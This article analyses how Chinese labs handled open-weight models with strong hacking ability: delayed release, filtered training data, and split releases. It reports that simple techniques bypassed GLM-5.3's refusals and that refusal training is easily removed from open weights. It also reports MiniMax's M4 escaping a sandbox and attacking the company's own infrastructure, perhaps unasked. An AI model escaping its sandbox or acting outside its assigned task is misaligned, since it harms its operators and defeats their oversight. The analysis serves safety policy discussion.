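Chinese companies have made joint safety promises before. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses them alongside the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. Those commitments, also voluntary, encouraged AI companies to identify red lines for dangerous abilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. DeepSeek's policy goes further in one respect, because it links particular test results to a decision about the weights.

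DeepSeek's release policy is also more public than its earlier safety work. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a report that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks without revealing what it tested or when. Experts attributed such secrecy to Beijing's vigilance about AI threats, which made companies wary of damaging confidence in their products. By contrast, Concordia published its evaluation of V4-Pro in November 2026, eight days before DeepSeek released the policy summary.

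Alibaba and Tencent have taken a more direct approach, announcing steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of publishing weights, according to 观察者网. DeepSeek's policy includes the same option, but only as one possible response to an unacceptable risk. Removing an ability doesn't depend on what a rival has published. It also lets a company release the weights on time, so commercial teams have less reason to oppose it. But it is difficult to remove enough of the ability, and Moonshot's similar attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro left much of it in place.

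## What companies have done with models that can hack

DeepSeek has yet to apply its new rules to a flagship model. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax had to decide sooner what to do, because each had built a model that it considered unusually good at hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights, and Moonshot left hacking material out of part of the training. MiniMax chose to give the public a weakened version of its model and a selected group the full version.

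| Model | Announced | Weights | Form of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August | Delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 24 October 2026 | November | Some abilities removed, plus a short delay |
| M4 (MiniMax) | 3 December 2026 | Promised, but not available on 4 December | Hosted access for now, with some abilities removed |
| MIM (MiniMax) | Results published 20 November 2026 | None | Refusal |

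MIM is an internal model that MiniMax used to attack experimental encryption schemes.

### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai released the weights on schedule, seven weeks before MOFCOM began to require registration. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the American standards agency dates the download to two weeks after the announcement.

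Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training, the practice on tasks that follows a model's initial training on text. The improvement in hacking was partly deliberate, since Z.ai let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Its speed may still have surprised the company, which calls the ability "emergent" on the *GLM-5.3* model card and writes that it developed faster than expected.

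Z.ai's own scores show where the model improved most:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning Chrome flaws into exploits (41 flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: writing exploits within six hours (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved |

Baptista and Chen attribute the scores in the last column to Mythos 5, while Z.ai attributes them to Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model. GLM-5.3 leads on CyberGym by about ten of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be luck, but it trails in writing exploits by far too much for luck to explain.

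EconoTimes reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the model better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. Four months before the announcement was mid-April, a week after Mythos Preview appeared.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3 performed roughly as well as Mythos Preview on these tests, which supports Lambert's view that it had reached Mythos level. It was still clearly behind the newer Mythos 5.

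### What the delay achieved

Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are included when someone downloads the model, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified it.

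*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) also found that simple techniques got past the model's refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open Chinese models. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on it.

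Two weeks was also a short head start for defenders. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and even they found flaws faster than maintainers could patch them. The delay could have given Z.ai time to improve the model's refusals or warn a few partners, but not to get much of the world's software patched.

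Z.ai still presented the release as helpful to defenders. According to SemiAnalysis, it reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, found with Chinese security teams. The oldest dated from 1981, and some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high in severity, while SemiAnalysis describes 1,097 as medium to high, a looser category. Axios also credits Z.ai's GLM models in general with finding the flaws, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

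If Z.ai reported these flaws to the industry ministry, as China's rules may have required, officials had a good idea of what its models could do before the company released the weights. There is no public sign that they objected.

Z.ai also started a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives defenders access to the model. Z.ai's best argument for openness came from Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Safeguards can block defenders because requests to study an attack can closely resemble requests to carry one out.

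*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from deeplearning.ai, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register to use their best models for exploits. Z.ai has since released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of the full GLM-5.3 in one month.

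Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (reported in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst fears, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving hacking out of the training

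Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the tasks the model practised on, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

If the "absolute" frontier in Moonshot's aim includes closed models, the company can publish any model that hacks no better than the best American one, however far ahead of other open models it is. Under DeepSeek's rules, by contrast, a model that only matched the best closed models would fall into the strictest category. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British government tests and was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, so it seems to have advanced the open frontier without violating Moonshot's aim.

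Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the announcement. It released them that month, but the exact day is unclear. Moonshot had also announced Kimi K3 before its weights were ready, so the wait is weak evidence of a safety concern.

The company measured the effect of the filtering on an internal test in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment:

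| Version | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| A similar version without the filtering | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The filtering doubled the failures but reduced the successes by only about a tenth. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. Someone who gets a single try, perhaps because a failed attack would set off an alarm, faces twice the risk of failing. Someone who can try again loses much less. If each try were independent, the filtered model would succeed at least once in two tries 96.4% of the time:

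1 − 0.19² = 0.964

That is better than the unfiltered version does in one try. But real tries aren't independent, because some tasks are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries. If those tasks matter most in a serious attack, the filtering did more good than the average suggests. Moonshot's two percentages don't show whether it did.

K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor on the test, probably because Moonshot built it from that predecessor. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot made the model by training Kimi K3 further and removed hacking data from parts of that process. Whatever K3 already knew about hacking presumably stayed, so removing the data mainly slowed the growth of that ability. The extra training also made the model a better programmer, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that better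 programming brings better hacking.

The comparison also means that Moonshot has, or had, an unpublished version that was better at hacking. That version may have been just an experiment to measure the filter, but if it was a finished product, Moonshot withheld it and published the weaker model instead.

### Filtering compared with training a model to refuse

A model that has learned both to write working exploits and to decline requests for them can look as safe from outside as a model that saw little material about exploits and may try to help but fail. The two behave very differently once someone has the weights.

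An attacker can misuse the first model just by weakening its habit of refusing, which takes fairly little further training. Misusing the second model is harder because it lacks the skill. The attacker has to supply the missing material and pay for enough training for the model to learn it, which gets harder the more material was missing.

The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Existing safeguards added after the main training lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information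 that someone gave it, so an attacker with good documents could get around some of the protection without retraining the model. Enough further training can also undo the filtering, as it can any other safeguard.

Filtering training data will probably work less well for hacking than for virology, because a coding model has to know how memory works and why programs crash, while it can do without most of virology. Hacking is also partly a skill that models learn through practice. A model that programs well already has much of the ability it needs to hack, and further training could teach it the rest.

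*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking to find out how much further training could add. The model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was reassuring at the time. GLM-5.3 is less reassuring, because Z.ai more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score by changing only the post-training. A good base model can therefore gain a lot of hacking ability late in its development.

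Z.ai is a leading lab and has the staff and computing power to do this, but most criminals don't. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes retraining it expensive as well as difficult. Moonshot's filtering therefore probably gives reasonable protection against a small gang but little against a rival lab or a well-funded intelligence agency. This is an inference from other models, because Moonshot's published figures cover only the model as released and don't show how quickly further training would restore the missing 9.5 points.

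Filtering makes a model worse at finding flaws, which makes it less useful to defenders too. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but it gave up some of that usefulness to reduce the risk. Z.ai accepted more risk and gave defenders a better tool.

### MiniMax M4: a split release

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*, although some reports give the date as 4 December. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters and was at first available only through the company's own services and the marketplace OpenRouter. On 4 December, the model's public repository contained a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming soon, but no weights or licence, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum.

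MiniMax gave unusually specific reasons for caution. Ma reports that during tests and training, M4 found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code used in real products. It also chained flaws together to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs), gain greater control of an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its systems in response. Ma doesn't say whether researchers had asked the model to attack those systems. If they hadn't, the incident raises concerns about control as well as misuse.

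MiniMax also said that M4 could break modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. The company had published a set of such attacks on 20 November. According to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), they target research designs, old competition entries and puzzles set as public challenges. They don't break AES, RSA or SHA-256, the standards that protect most internet traffic and stored data.

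In one public challenge based on McEliece encryption, MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, including 55 for puzzles with no published solution. Its attacks ran up to 43,400 times faster than existing programs. The internal model produced most of the findings, and MiniMax's researchers organised and checked them.

MiniMax has kept its cipher-cracking model, MIM, private. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that MiniMax has released neither the weights nor an API, though qualified researchers can request access by email. MiniMax has published the attack code, which lets cryptographers check the results. Few people rely on the schemes it attacks, so the code is much less dangerous than a model that could look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

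MIM may be M4 before MiniMax weakened it, or a separate model that specialises in cyber work. MiniMax called MIM its latest internal model two weeks before launching M4, and it reports overlapping abilities for the two. If MIM is the unweakened M4, the refusal in the table and the split release are two parts of the same decision.

MiniMax weakened the attack abilities of the public version of M4 and reserved a full "cyber edition" for vetted research institutions, according to CoinLab, citing a German report. Ma says the recipients are a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". It is unclear from the public accounts which institutions these are, or whether they will run the full model themselves or use it on MiniMax's servers. The difference matters because a copy on somebody else's machines can leak.

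It is also uncertain how MiniMax weakened the public version of M4. The company trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them, so one guess is that it made two versions and included a hacking specialist in only one. If it instead trained a finished model to be worse at hacking, research on other safeguards suggests that people with the weights could undo the change fairly easily.

No independent hacking test of M4 seems to have appeared by early December. In MiniMax's own comparison, M4 was the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 general tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro led on the other three, but *MiniMax M4 출시* notes that the conditions weren't always equal. For example, one of MiniMax's own models graded two of the tests. Outsiders can already test the hosted version's hacking ability, but they will need the weights to find out how much of the missing ability further training can restore.

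### Why the companies held back

All three companies cited safety as at least part of the reason for their decisions. That explanation is believable, but each company gave up so little that it could have made the same decision without being very worried about hacking. Z.ai waited two weeks, and it may even have earned some money in that time, since SemiAnalysis lists a paid coding plan among the first ways to use the model. Moonshot's filtering did little visible harm to its model's main selling point. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

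Export law is a weak explanation for two of the cases because of their timing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before Announcement No. 48. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after it, but a lab can't remove data from a large model's training that quickly, so Moonshot must have decided to do so earlier. The talks between officials and AI companies began in June, and Z.ai took part in them. Either company may have wanted to look responsible before the ministries wrote the rules.

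MiniMax had more reason to think about the law, because M4 is over the draft's size limit and a weakened public version would be less likely to fall under the entries on hacking. MiniMax had registered some models for open release in October, but it isn't clear whether M4 was one of them.

However, export law doesn't explain why MiniMax limited the full version to domestic institutions, at least if they use it on MiniMax's servers, because the draft exempts hosted access. MiniMax may find Chinese institutions easier to vet, or it may want to avoid trouble with officials or give Chinese researchers an advantage. Anthropic's early access programme left out Chinese companies, so MiniMax's domestic limit doesn't by itself show that the state was involved.

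Reputation probably mattered to all three. Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources cited by China Daily. Its previous model had drawn criticism for helping with attacks, so it had reason to avoid being linked to another, such as one on a hospital, before the listing. MiniMax badly needed a success after complaints about the pricing of its previous flagship, and TMTPost's title describes M4 as keeping the company alive.

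Warning that a model can hack may also attract customers who want a strong coding model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores in the same announcement as the delay, and MiniMax said publicly that its model had broken into the company's own systems. The outside tests of GLM-5.3 confirmed that the danger Z.ai described was real, but MiniMax's claims about attacking real systems still rest on its own account.

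None of the public accounts mentions an official order to delay or weaken any of these models. Liu Wei, the Beijing academic quoted by Ma, calls the tighter rules "self-initiated", though a state-run newspaper would have little reason to print the opposite. MiniMax launched M4 on the same day that DeepSeek announced its policy, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly disclosed new limits. Companies watching the same rivals and draft rules could easily adopt similar measures at about the same time, but a private instruction from officials could also have produced this pattern.
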